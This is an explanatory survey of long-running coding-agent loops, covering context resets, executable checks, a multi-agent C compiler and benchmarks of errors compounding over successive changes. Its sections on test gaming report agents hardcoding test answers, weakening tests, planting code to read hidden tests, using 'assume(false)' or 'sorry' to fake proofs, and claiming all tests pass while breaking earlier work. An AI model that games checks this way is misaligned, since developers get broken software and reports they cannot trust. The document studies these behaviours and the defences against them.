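Keeping the complete record is another safeguard. The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* saves every session event outside the context window, so an agent can go back and read a passage that a summary left out, though it may not do so. In the harness study, three Nemotron models and one from Mistral rarely used a tool that brought back removed output, and having it didn't improve their accuracy. A stronger model might make better use of it. Even if agents don't use the record, developers can use it to find out where a loop went wrong.

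### Sonnet 4.5 needed resets and Opus 4.5 mostly didn't

Anthropic's first long-running harness used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to stop work too early. Compaction didn't fix this because it shortened the conversation without starting a new one, and Anthropic concluded that the harness needed full context resets. When Anthropic ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early, and *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

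This seems to contradict the November post, in which Opus 4.5 with compaction still couldn't build a good web application, but that agent had only a short prompt to work from. In the later system, one agent wrote a full specification, another built one feature at a time in a single session with automatic compaction, and an evaluator tested the result. Opus 4.5 apparently still needed the work divided into parts, but it no longer needed a fresh context for each one. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also dropped the division into parts, and the builder worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program.

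Anthropic staff disagree about when the change happened. Prabaker says in the talk that Opus 4.5 still showed context anxiety, which disappeared with Opus 4.6. Neither account gives a frequency for the behaviour, so an outsider can't tell which is right. In both accounts, a newer model made the resets unnecessary, at least for this team's web applications. This is a reason for other developers to test again whether resets help whenever they change models, including when they move to a cheaper one.

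### Does the plugin keep the benefit?

Huntley's loop starts a new session for each task, while Anthropic's Ralph Wiggum plugin keeps one session going with compaction. Prabaker and Wilson describe this difference, the same one that bothered Dex. Huntley dismisses the plugin in a line at the top of his post and links to a video with his reasons.

The plugin keeps much of what makes the loop useful. It can run the same tests and read the same plan from disk. Unlike Huntley's shell line, it also has a maximum number of iterations and a phrase the agent must produce when it has finished. But it doesn't start each iteration with an empty conversation. By Anthropic's own account, that was a serious loss for a model like Sonnet 4.5, and Huntley and Dex had a good case for starting fresh. The loss may be small for Opus 4.6, since Prabaker and Wilson got good results from a single session with compaction.

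Neither speaker endorsed the fixed thresholds that an audience member proposed for how full a context window may get before quality drops. Wilson said the choice between fresh sessions and a continuous one should depend on the task and on testing. Prabaker still saw uses for resets but hopes models will eventually let him remove them.

The evidence for resets comes largely from Huntley, Dex and Anthropic's engineers, who describe what happened on their own projects, usually after changing several things at once. None of the experiments above runs the same model on the same long coding job with the same budget, once in a continuous session and once with resets and written notes. CompAct-Bench comes closest, but its conversations are too short to settle the question.

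Until someone runs that comparison, the best guide is probably how well the work divides into separate pieces. An agent can finish and commit each of the date library's thirty pieces separately, so a reset between them wastes little beyond the tokens spent on rereading. Stopping halfway through Abenhaïm's change to his editor panel would have left the code inconsistent. Compaction is safer for a job like that, because a reset in the middle would remove the agent's reasoning when it is most needed to understand the files.

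## Tests, types and other executable checks

An executable check is a program that accepts or rejects an agent's work, such as a compiler, a test or a proof checker. An agent that starts with an empty conversation has to run one to find out whether last night's `add_months` worked, and so does any script that decides whether to merge the change. Huntley calls these checks back pressure, and he would add to a loop anything that rejects bad code, including security scanners.

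Every kind of check misses something. The table shows how seven kinds would handle `add_months`, a function that should return 28 February 2026 when it adds one month to 31 January 2026. The waiting times are rough estimates and depend on the project.

| Check | Rejects | Lets through | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | A call that passes text instead of a date | A function that returns every date unchanged | Seconds, or minutes in a large project |
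| Linter or architecture rule | An unused variable, or a date function that uses network code | Any wrong date in tidy code | Seconds |
| Unit test | The wrong answer for 31 January | The wrong answer for a date nobody tested | Seconds |
| End-to-end test | A booking page that shows the wrong renewal date | Faults on pages the test doesn't open | Minutes |
| Property-based test | Any generated date that breaks a stated rule | Mistakes that no rule covers | Seconds to hours |
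| Comparison with a reference | Any generated date on which two libraries differ | Mistakes that both libraries make | Seconds to hours |
| Formal proof | Code that could break the specification for any date at all | Anything the specification leaves out | Seconds to hours, once a proof exists |

### From types to reference programs

A type checker reads code without running it and checks that each value is of the kind the surrounding code expects. Rust's compiler does this before the program can run. Plain JavaScript has no such step. *Backpressure is all you need* describes how a developer could pass a component the wrong kind of argument and learn about it only when somebody clicked a button and the page failed. Huntley insists that anyone who runs a loop in a language like JavaScript add a type checker, and predicts a "bonfire of outcomes" for those who don't.

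A linter also reads code without running it, but it looks for patterns that the team has banned. Architecture rules limit which parts of a program may use which others. They suit loops that start each run with fresh context. The agent in a new run may never read the documentation about keeping network code out of the date functions, but a rule that rejects the import will still block the change.

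Unit tests run one function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. End-to-end tests operate the whole program as a user would, like the browser tests in Anthropic's harness. A program can pass all its unit tests and still fail end to end, because two functions that each work alone may number the months differently, with January as 0 in one and 1 in the other.

A property-based testing tool checks a rule against hundreds of generated inputs, looking for one that breaks it. One rule for `add_months` is that the result must be a real date. A rule that adding a month and then subtracting one must return the original date would reject correct code, because 31 January becomes 28 February and then 28 January. An agent that has to satisfy that rule will break the function.

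Fuzz testing is a cruder method that feeds a program random or mutated input and checks whether it crashes or hangs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) applied it to ten utility programs, each in an existing version and an AI-written one, and found 24 distinct failures, only five of them in the AI-written versions. This doesn't show that the AI-written versions are more correct, because a program can pass a fuzz test and still print wrong answers.

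When another program already does the job, its output can serve as the right answer. The `compare-results` script in the search example does this, using the current search as the reference. Nobody has to write down expected results, so a tool can try as many inputs as time allows. But to pass, the new program also has to copy the old one's mistakes.

### Strictness against speed

The agent waits for a result after every attempt, so a slow check reduces the number of attempts it can make. In *scales of feedback time in software development*, a developer estimates from experience that the wait grows roughly tenfold from compilers to automated tests, and tenfold again at each later stage up to live use. If an agent needs five minutes to write each attempt, it can make about 93 attempts in eight hours with a ten-second check, but only 32 with a ten-minute check.

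Huntley describes a trade-off between the speed of the loop and correctness. He chose Rust for the CURSED compiler because he wanted strict checks. Rust compiles slowly, so each check takes longer, and models seldom write valid Rust on the first attempt, so the agent needs more checks. A less strict language would speed up the loop but let more mistakes through to later runs. Huntley doesn't claim to know the right balance and tells his readers to experiment.

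He usually compromises by having the agent run only the tests for the unit it has just changed. This is quick, but it misses cases where a repair to `add_months` breaks another function. For most projects, it is sensible to run the narrow tests on every attempt and the whole suite before each commit.

### Macedo's five levels

Macedo ranks checks by how firm their verdicts are:

1. A deterministic result, such as an assertion, a stored output that must match, or an exit code (the number a program returns to report success or failure).
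2. A rule about the text, such as a linter or a required data format.
3. Delayed evidence from the field, such as tests, a deployment or a customer's response.
4. A model's judgement against a rubric.
5. A person's approval.

He calls levels 1 and 2 the autonomous zone because these checks run immediately and need no one's opinion. Of the fifty loops he classified from the Loop Library, 50% rely mainly on level 1 and 20% on level 2, so 70% are in this zone. Another 6% rely mainly on level 3, 22% on a model judge (level 4), and one loop on a person. His main advice is not to treat a model's opinion as if it were an exit code (level 1).

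Tests are oddly placed in this ranking. A unit test finishes in seconds and returns an exit code, so it could just as well be at level 1, and the 6% probably understates how many of the loops depend on tests. A high rank doesn't mean that a check covers much. A test at level 3 can detect that `add_months` returns the wrong day, which a linter at level 2 can't.

Like Macedo's other figures, these percentages describe designs, and a loop with a level 1 check can still produce broken software.

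### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes the best-known attempt to steer a large loop with executable checks. Carlini assigned 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and he wanted this one to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When he published the result in February 2026, the agents had worked for two weeks over nearly 2,000 sessions, reading 2 billion tokens and writing 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

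Each agent ran in its own isolated container, inside a shell loop much like Huntley's. It claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced one of them to pick a different task. No agent directed the others, and none had internet access.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the environment. He wanted a nearly perfect verifier because an agent will otherwise solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs and wrote new tests for the mistakes he saw. Near the end, new features began to break old ones often, so he added continuous integration, which runs the tests on every commit, and stricter rules to block commits that broke existing code.

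He also designed the test output for agents with a limited context window. The test program printed a few lines and sent the details to a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on one line so that a text search would find both. Left alone, the agents spent hours running tests, so a `--fast` option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time so that it could recognise regressions, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

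This worked while there were hundreds of independent tests to share out. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. Each agent could now work on a different bug in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with Claude's compiler, and finding those pairs took a further search.

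The finished compiler had 100,000 lines. It could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, and it could also compile the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

Carlini acknowledges that the compiler still had defects. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up on x86. The compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so it calls GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, were still buggy, so his demonstration used GCC's. The compiler also failed on some projects, and the code it produced with all optimisations on was slower than GCC's with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke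 what already worked.

Carlini kept changing the tests while the agents wrote the compiler. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) quotes a reader who objected that a human engineer had constantly redesigned the tests and worked around the agents' collisions, and Carlini's own account largely supports this.

In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, reviewed a compiler written by agents. He found a competent textbook design, but some choices suggested that the agents had optimised for passing tests. He doubted that the compiler would work well beyond its test suite.

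John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that generate random C programs to find compiler bugs, used two of them, Csmith and YARPGen, to test Claude's compiler. Users had already reported that it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr kept generating programs, shrank each one that failed to a few lines and gave it to Codex so that it could repair the compiler. In one case, the compiler could treat the negative of an unsigned number as a signed number, which gives a different value. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no further mistranslations.

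Regehr's result partly answers Lattner. The faults were so basic that Regehr would never expect them in a serious compiler, yet they had gone undetected despite a 99% pass rate. But Regehr had also thought the design might be hopelessly specialised for its original tests, and it wasn't on the part of C that his tools cover. Carlini's loop could probably have found most of these bugs itself if its checks had included random programs.

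### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent could satisfy a unit test for `add_months` with this:

```python
def add_months(date, n):
    if date == Date(2026, 1, 31) and n == 1:
        return Date(2026, 2, 28)
    return date
```

The code compiles and passes the linter and its only test. However, its last line is a placeholder for the real implementation, and the lines above it are a special case for that test. The agent could also weaken the test by changing the expected date or marking the test to be skipped.

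Huntley found placeholders so often in CURSED that he added a line to his prompt, in capital letters, forbidding them. Early in the project, the agents sometimes ignored it. He attributes the placeholders to the models' training, which he says rewards code that compiles. He deals with them by running more loops that search for placeholders and add them to the plan.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues such behaviour in software tasks. Agents changed tests, assertions and stored outputs, wrote code that depended on the names of test files, and downloaded other people's fixes for the same bug. Many cases are less blatant than the function above. In Carbon, a date library, an agent added a condition and cited the setup of a visible test to justify it. Such a condition may be what the software needs, or it may fail for users with different settings.

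### How often agents do this

Estimates of how often models cheat on tests depend heavily on what researchers count as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by using coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is a cheat. The leading models of the time cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that agents could solve honestly, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second suite that tested those features in combination. For a database, the visible tests covered filtering, joining and grouping separately, and the hidden tests used them in one query. The specification required the combinations to work, so a program that met it would pass both suites.

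Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden test pass rates was at most 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points in the worst cases, where the program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent's "compiler" consisted of 2,900 lines that looked up the test programs in a table and returned stored answers. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, but the fit was loose (R² = 0.21), so code size is a poor predictor of the gap on any single project.

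More attempts didn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI compared three outer loops, including one modelled on Huntley's. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points in all three. It stayed above zero however long the agents worked, and it grew in some of the worst cases.

They go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, because an agent may have tried to make the features work together and failed. It counts a solution as a cheat only if a monitor finds copied test values or fixed answers in the code, and it reports cheats as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. If 40 of 100 solutions pass and 10 of those are cheats, the rate is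 25%. The software is broken in both cases, but the remedy for an honest failure is more visible tests of combined features, while cheating requires better protection of the tests.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, which seems to contradict *ImpossibleBench*. This is probably because SpecBench tasks can be solved honestly and stronger models do so more often, while on an impossible task extra ability only helps a model cheat.

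METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered the problem in June 2026 while testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that rewrote Abenhaïm's editor panel. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In one task, the model planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

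| How METR scored detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It detected a higher cheating rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, though it adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect such rates. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions. A developer who counts only passing tests is using the scoring in the last row.

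### Hidden tests, locked files and a clean copy

A hidden test for 31 March would expose the fake `add_months`. But if the loop reports each hidden-test failure to the next run, the agents can fit the code to those tests as well, though more slowly. It is safer to keep some tests for the final decision and replace them once their results have guided a repair. Tests also have to run the agent's code, and METR's experience shows that this code may be able to read the tests if both are in the same environment.

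Making test files read-only stops an agent from weakening them, if it can't change the permissions back. The agent can still write special cases into its own code to pass the tests. Read-only tests also block legitimate work when a requirement changes and the old test is wrong, so someone has to update the test before the loop can continue.

The final check can run in a clean environment. A script takes a fresh copy of the project with its original tests and settings, adds only the source files that the agent was supposed to change, and runs all the checks there. This keeps out edited tests, altered settings and leftover files from the agent's machine. The fake `add_months` would still pass, because it is in one of the files that the script copies.

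Tests with generated inputs are harder to cheat on, because an agent can't store answers for programs that Csmith hasn't generated yet. Macedo also recommends running each new test on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the new code, where it should pass. This catches tests that can never fail. He adds that telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it.

All these defences protect only requirements that somebody has already turned into a check. Locking the test files, for example, won't help when a test is missing. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists verification under incomplete feedback among the open problems of agent harnesses.

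### When the check is a proof

Tests check some inputs, while a formal proof covers all of them. An episode of the podcast Signals and Threads explains how a type can nearly be a specification. For example, a sorting function's type can require the output to be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. The compiler then accepts any sorting method that meets these requirements and rejects everything else.

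Several tools apply the idea to whole programs. In Lean, a person or a machine writes out a proof, and a small trusted program checks it. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds specifications and intermediate facts to the code, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 43 software projects, 30 of them adapted from Python libraries. The agents had to write 743 functions and use Lean's checker to prove that the functions met 2,705 specifications. In a small banking example, one specification requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero. A proof of this holds for every account and every ledger. But if this were the only specification, a function that also deleted all the other accounts would meet it.

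The best of four model set-ups completed 27 projects. All four failed on the same ten projects, even when the agents were given working code and only had to write the proofs. The unsolved specifications were mostly about behaviour that several parts of a program share. Agents tried to prove them one by one instead of building up reusable intermediate results. Letting agents write the code sometimes helped, because they could choose a simpler method that was easier to prove, but on harder projects their rewrites broke proofs elsewhere.

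A method that is easy to prove correct may be slow, and it will still pass verification if the specification doesn't cover speed. *AxDafny* (2026) therefore runs verified programs against ordinary tests with time limits.

Agents can also game proof checkers. Verus lets an author declare a fact without proving it, which is useful for facts about hardware. But a false statement implies any other, so if an agent writes `assume(false)`, Verus reports no errors even though the agent has proved nothing, as *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes. In Lean, an agent could leave a gap marked `sorry`, add an axiom or weaken the statement it has to prove. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) blocks all three by freezing the statement, rejecting any `sorry` and allowing only listed axioms.

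Ye and colleagues use similar defences. They copy only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh project, reject unapproved axioms, and use a set of rules and a model to look for subtler tricks. They also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet or that the supplied code was wrong, giving agents an honest alternative to cheating. Other loops could do the same. While they were building the benchmark, these proofs exposed several errors that their manual review had missed.

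A valid proof can also miss a fault. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote and proved security software, including an implementation of SSH, the protocol for secure remote logins. An agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order of those fields. The opening handshake worked too. The mistake appeared when the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, and the first encrypted packet failed.

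## How unnoticed mistakes build up over many runs

In an unattended loop, the next run might have started before anyone connected the SSH program to OpenSSH, and that run would have built on the swapped fields.

If each run has a 95% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With a 99% chance per run, it is about 82%. Each run needs a success rate of about 96.6% to give a 50% chance that all 20 succeed.

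Real runs aren't independent. Failures cluster in hard projects, so more projects avoid failure than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose runs always succeed in half of all projects and succeed 90% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is still 95%, but 56% of projects get through 20 runs without a failure. A later run may also repair an earlier mistake, but a mistake can make the next run more likely to fail because it starts from broken code.

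### 280 chains of twenty requests

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), two researchers at Amazon, measured all three effects in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They tested ten models on BOBA-Bench, a benchmark they built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It contains 280 chains, each consisting of 20 successive change requests to one project.

Each request comes from a point in a project's history where the developers changed both the code and its tests. Claude models wrote each specification from the new tests without seeing the developers' solution, and the tests stay hidden from the agent. The median specification has about 500 words, and the developers' median solution changed 73 lines. The researchers kept a chain only if the developers' own changes passed every hidden test at every step.

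Each request gives the agent one specification in a fresh conversation, along with the code as the previous request left it. The agent can run programs and tests, has no limit on model calls, and submits when it considers the work finished. A separate grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and the earlier ones. The next request follows whatever the result, which the agent never learns, and the agent doesn't know that it is working on a chain. A submission is a silent miss if it fails the hidden tests for its own request, and a regression if it breaks a test that passed before.

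A chain is complete if the code after request 20 passes every hidden test that still applies. Each model made eight attempts at each chain, and on average the models completed 51%. The strict measure also requires every request to pass when the agent submits it and no passing test ever to break. By that measure the average was a little over 39%. Here are the best model, the worst and three in between:

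| Model | Complete after request 20 | No failure at any point | At least one regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

Among chains that had not yet failed, roughly 3% to 6% of requests produced the first failure, depending on the model, and this rate was no lower at the end of a chain than at the beginning. Compounding each model's rate over 20 requests predicts its strict score to within three percentage points, because the strict measure ignores everything after the first failure.

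The looser measure gives credit for repairs. In the models' first attempts, 1,697 chains broke at some point, and 360 of them were fully working again after request 20.

The models also tended to fail on the same chains. On their first attempts, all ten models completed 46 of the chains and none completed another 44. If they had failed independently, the expected number of chains in each group would have been below one. When two models both failed on a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. A second model is therefore likely to fail where the first one did. Repeated attempts helped more. On average, a model completed 71% of the chains at least once in eight attempts, though an operator would need a good check to know which attempt to keep.

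Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% of chains with the 95% success rate on individual requests that start from the developers' code. Inside the chains, the models completed only 66% to 84% of requests, but this exaggerates how much worse they became at new work, because a request doesn't count as complete while a test from an earlier request is still failing. In 18% of the 55,545 graded requests, the only problem was an old failure that the agent hadn't repaired. New failures appeared in 8.6%.

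### Verified code and unverified code

Agents might do worse in chains because they write code that is hard to extend, or because they build on unnoticed mistakes. These problems need different fixes, so the researchers tested the two explanations separately.

To test the first, they had each agent work through the start of a chain, retrying each request until its code passed the hidden tests. The agent then attempted the next request eight times from its own verified code and eight times from the developers' code at the same point. Across eleven models, the success rate on the agent's own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, with an average loss of one point. Only three models had a loss that was clearly more than chance. The comparison has to leave out places where an agent never produced a passing version, which are presumably among the hardest.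 In the remaining places, it made little difference who had written the code.

To test the second, they went back to silent misses and gave the agent the next request as if the previous one had succeeded. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake couldn't count twice. After a silent miss, five models failed the next request 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a verified success.

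Part of this increase has nothing to do with the mistake, because the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. For three models, the researchers therefore had the agent try the same requests from the developers' working code:

| Failure rate on the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a verified success | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After an unnoticed miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
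| Same requests as after the miss, on working code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison. Building on the mistake raised the failure rate by about 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The Fable 5 difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2 to 20 points. The failure rate also rose when the new request didn't touch the same code as the missed one, although those estimates are very uncertain.

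The success rate fell further as failures accumulated. Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of new requests when no earlier request had failed, but on only 61.1% when three or more had. Difficult chains have more failures to begin with, so the drop doesn't show how much harm each additional failure does.

Agents seldom fixed their earlier mistakes. Across all first attempts, 12,401 tests failed at some point, and only 27% of them ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Mistakes that weren't fixed by then were likely to remain until the end.

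### Why the agents didn't notice

The agents ran tests in 97% of requests, but submissions that followed a passing test run still failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely below the 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can repeat the misunderstanding in both its code and its test.

In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure included a regression, and 85% of those regressions broke something that an earlier request in the same chain had established. In 38.5% of first failures, every new test passed and only older behaviour broke. A loop that tests only the unit it has changed, as Huntley's often does, would accept those submissions.

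One case comes from Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are markers a programmer writes above a function. Two of them, when used alone, had to register the function as a command. GPT-5.6 did this correctly. Request 9 asked for a way to combine all three on one function and didn't mention using one alone.

The agent began request 9 with a fresh conversation. It looked through the project's history for existing behaviour to preserve and found that the decorators first appeared in the latest commit. It concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve," although that commit was its own work on request 8. It rewrote the decorators, checked that they worked in combination, saw all 41 application tests pass and submitted. The two decorators no longer registered anything when used alone, and they stayed broken for the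 rest of the chain.

A written handoff might have prevented this. BOBA-Bench passes on the code and its commit history but no notes from the previous conversation, and it tells agents not to modify tests. Ideally, Huntley's loop would have left a test for the single decorator and a sentence explaining why it mattered. In a side experiment, leaving the tests for accepted requests in the project raised success on the next request by four to five points for the two models with clean data. Those tests also revealed names and conventions that the new request relied on, so protection against regressions doesn't account for all of the improvement.

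Old tests can cause a regression too. In lkml, another Python project, request 2 specified an output format without a colon, but two of the project's visible tests still required one. Two requests later, Fable 5 ran those tests, saw them fail and put the colon back, although its current task was unrelated. It reported that all 87 tests passed, but it had undone part of requests 2 and 3, and the error remained until request 7.

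The researchers also ran several models through the same 280 chains in one continuous conversation per chain. Fable 5 passed every request in 65.7% of these chains, while its strict score with fresh conversations was 36.4% on the first attempt. For GPT-5.6 the figures were 43.9% and 32.5%. Cuadron and Gupta warn that the two kinds of score aren't interchangeable, so a controlled comparison of resets and continuous sessions is still missing. But the gap is a reason to suspect that a reset with no written notes can cause more failures.

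### Could another model spot the mistake?

A loop could have a second model review each change before the next run begins. To test this, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed every implementation, for a total of 21,800 reviews. The reviewers didn't know which model had written the code. They could write and run tests before accepting the work, rejecting it or abstaining.

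The ten reviewer models were right 53% of the time. Seven were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, distinguished correct from wrong implementations in only 19% of the pairs. The OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code.

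Half the code in this experiment was wrong, but a loop submits wrong code much less often. If nine of every 100 submissions are wrong, then at these rates Opus 5.5 would catch about two of them and reject about seven correct ones, while GPT-6 Astra would catch about five and reject about 53 correct ones.

The test was hard because the authors had already missed every one of these mistakes. A reviewer would probably catch more of the careless errors that an agent makes before it submits. The result applies to reviewers who judge finished code against a specification, and evaluators that run the program may do better. But asking another model in general terms to check the work is a weak way to catch mistakes that the first one missed.

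### "Verification failed"

The study's most useful experiment tested how little an outsider has to tell an agent. The researchers repeated the chains, but if a hidden test from the current request or an earlier one failed after any of the first 19 requests, they gave the agent one repair round before the next request. In that round, the agent got a fresh conversation with the specification and a message that external verification had failed, which didn't name the fault.

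Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 gained the most, rising from 46.4% to 68.6%. The three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 with a gain of 1.1 points, improved so little that the gains could be due to chance. The other seven models improved by more than chance would explain.

The repair rounds also raised the share of chains with at least one regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because the agent had to fix code without the conversation in which it wrote that code. According to the paper, repair added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. The median number of calls rose by only 17 to 163, perhaps because many chains needed few repair rounds or none.

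Telling the model about the failure made the difference, not starting a new conversation. In a separate test with three models, the researchers opened a new conversation on the broken code without mentioning the failure. Two models did about as well on the next request as they had in the old conversation, and Fable 5 did slightly worse.

In another set of experiments, five models received the message in the same conversation as the mistake. One round repaired 29% to 45% of the mistakes, depending on the model. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, about as often as after a request that had passed the first time. After a failed repair, the next request failed 23% to 31% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repair, because easy mistakes are more likely to be repaired.

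Telling the agent which tests had failed worked better than repeating that something was wrong. In the continuous conversation, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its misses after one bare message, 44% after up to three and 54% after up to eight. Naming the failing tests once brought it to 46%. The advantage was larger with fresh conversations, where the results for two models are complete:

| Misses repaired, with fresh conversations | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
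|---|---|---|
| One bare message | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| Up to four bare messages | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| One message naming the failing tests | 44.5% | 37.1% |

When agents had the names, they changed more code and broke more of it. They broke a previously passing test in about 12% of these rounds. After a bare message, the rate was 7% for Opus 5.5 and 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Cuadron and Gupta advise people to try a feature before asking for another that depends on it, and to describe what they saw. Someone who opens the booking page and writes "a renewal from 31 January shows 31 February" gives the agent much more information than someone who writes "the dates are wrong".

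### When the outsider is wrong

An outside check sometimes rejects good work. The researchers simulated this on 100 chains with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, running each chain as one continuous conversation. They reported every real failure and also rejected a random share of correct submissions.

| Chains completed | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 44% | 49% |
| Accurate feedback | 60% | 64% |
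| One in ten correct submissions rejected | 58% | 64% |
| Half of correct submissions rejected | 47% | 53% |

A false alarm rarely did much harm by itself. The agent usually changed something, but the work still passed in about 98% of cases. However, the unnecessary rounds took time, and when half of the correct submissions were rejected, these rounds made up about a third of all model calls.

False alarms are riskier when each repair starts with a fresh conversation. In fresh conversations with one false alarm for every ten correct submissions, 3.5% to 11.4% of false alarms led the agent to break a passing test, compared with 1.4% to 1.7% of all false alarms in continuous conversations. The paper's statement that completion never fell below the level without feedback is true only of the continuous conversations. In fresh ones, GPT-5.6 completed 41% of chains with occasional false alarms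 and 49% with no feedback, although this drop is only just within the range of chance.

These figures make the strict reviewers look even worse. GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of correct implementations, more than the highest false-alarm rate in this experiment, and also accepted many incorrect ones. A loop that acted on its verdicts would probably use many calls for little or no gain.

### How far the results reach

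All the projects are in Python, and half had no more than 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain. The simple harness in the main experiment doesn't seem to explain the results, because other harnesses didn't improve them on a subset of 58 chains.

The specifications are a more serious concern, because models both wrote and audited them. Another model re-examined some of the 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795, about one in six of all failures, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. The raw totals may therefore overstate the agents' mistakes, though nobody has checked these labels by hand. Even so, another model or another attempt passed nearly all of the failed requests when starting from correct code, so few of them were impossible.

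Like the checks on the online shop's search, the benchmark's fixed tests also can't show whether the software is what someone wanted.

### Two other benchmarks of successive changes

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper drop with larger changes. Its benchmark has 98 milestones from seven open-source projects in five languages. A milestone is a group of related commits, and the agent can start one only after finishing the milestones it depends on.

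Their main score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it falls sharply if either is low. Recall is the share of tests for new behaviour that the agent makes pass. Precision is roughly the number of tests it fixes divided by the number it fixes or breaks. If the agent fixes eight of ten required tests and breaks four others, recall is 80%, precision is about 69% after the benchmark's small adjustment, and the score is about 74%.

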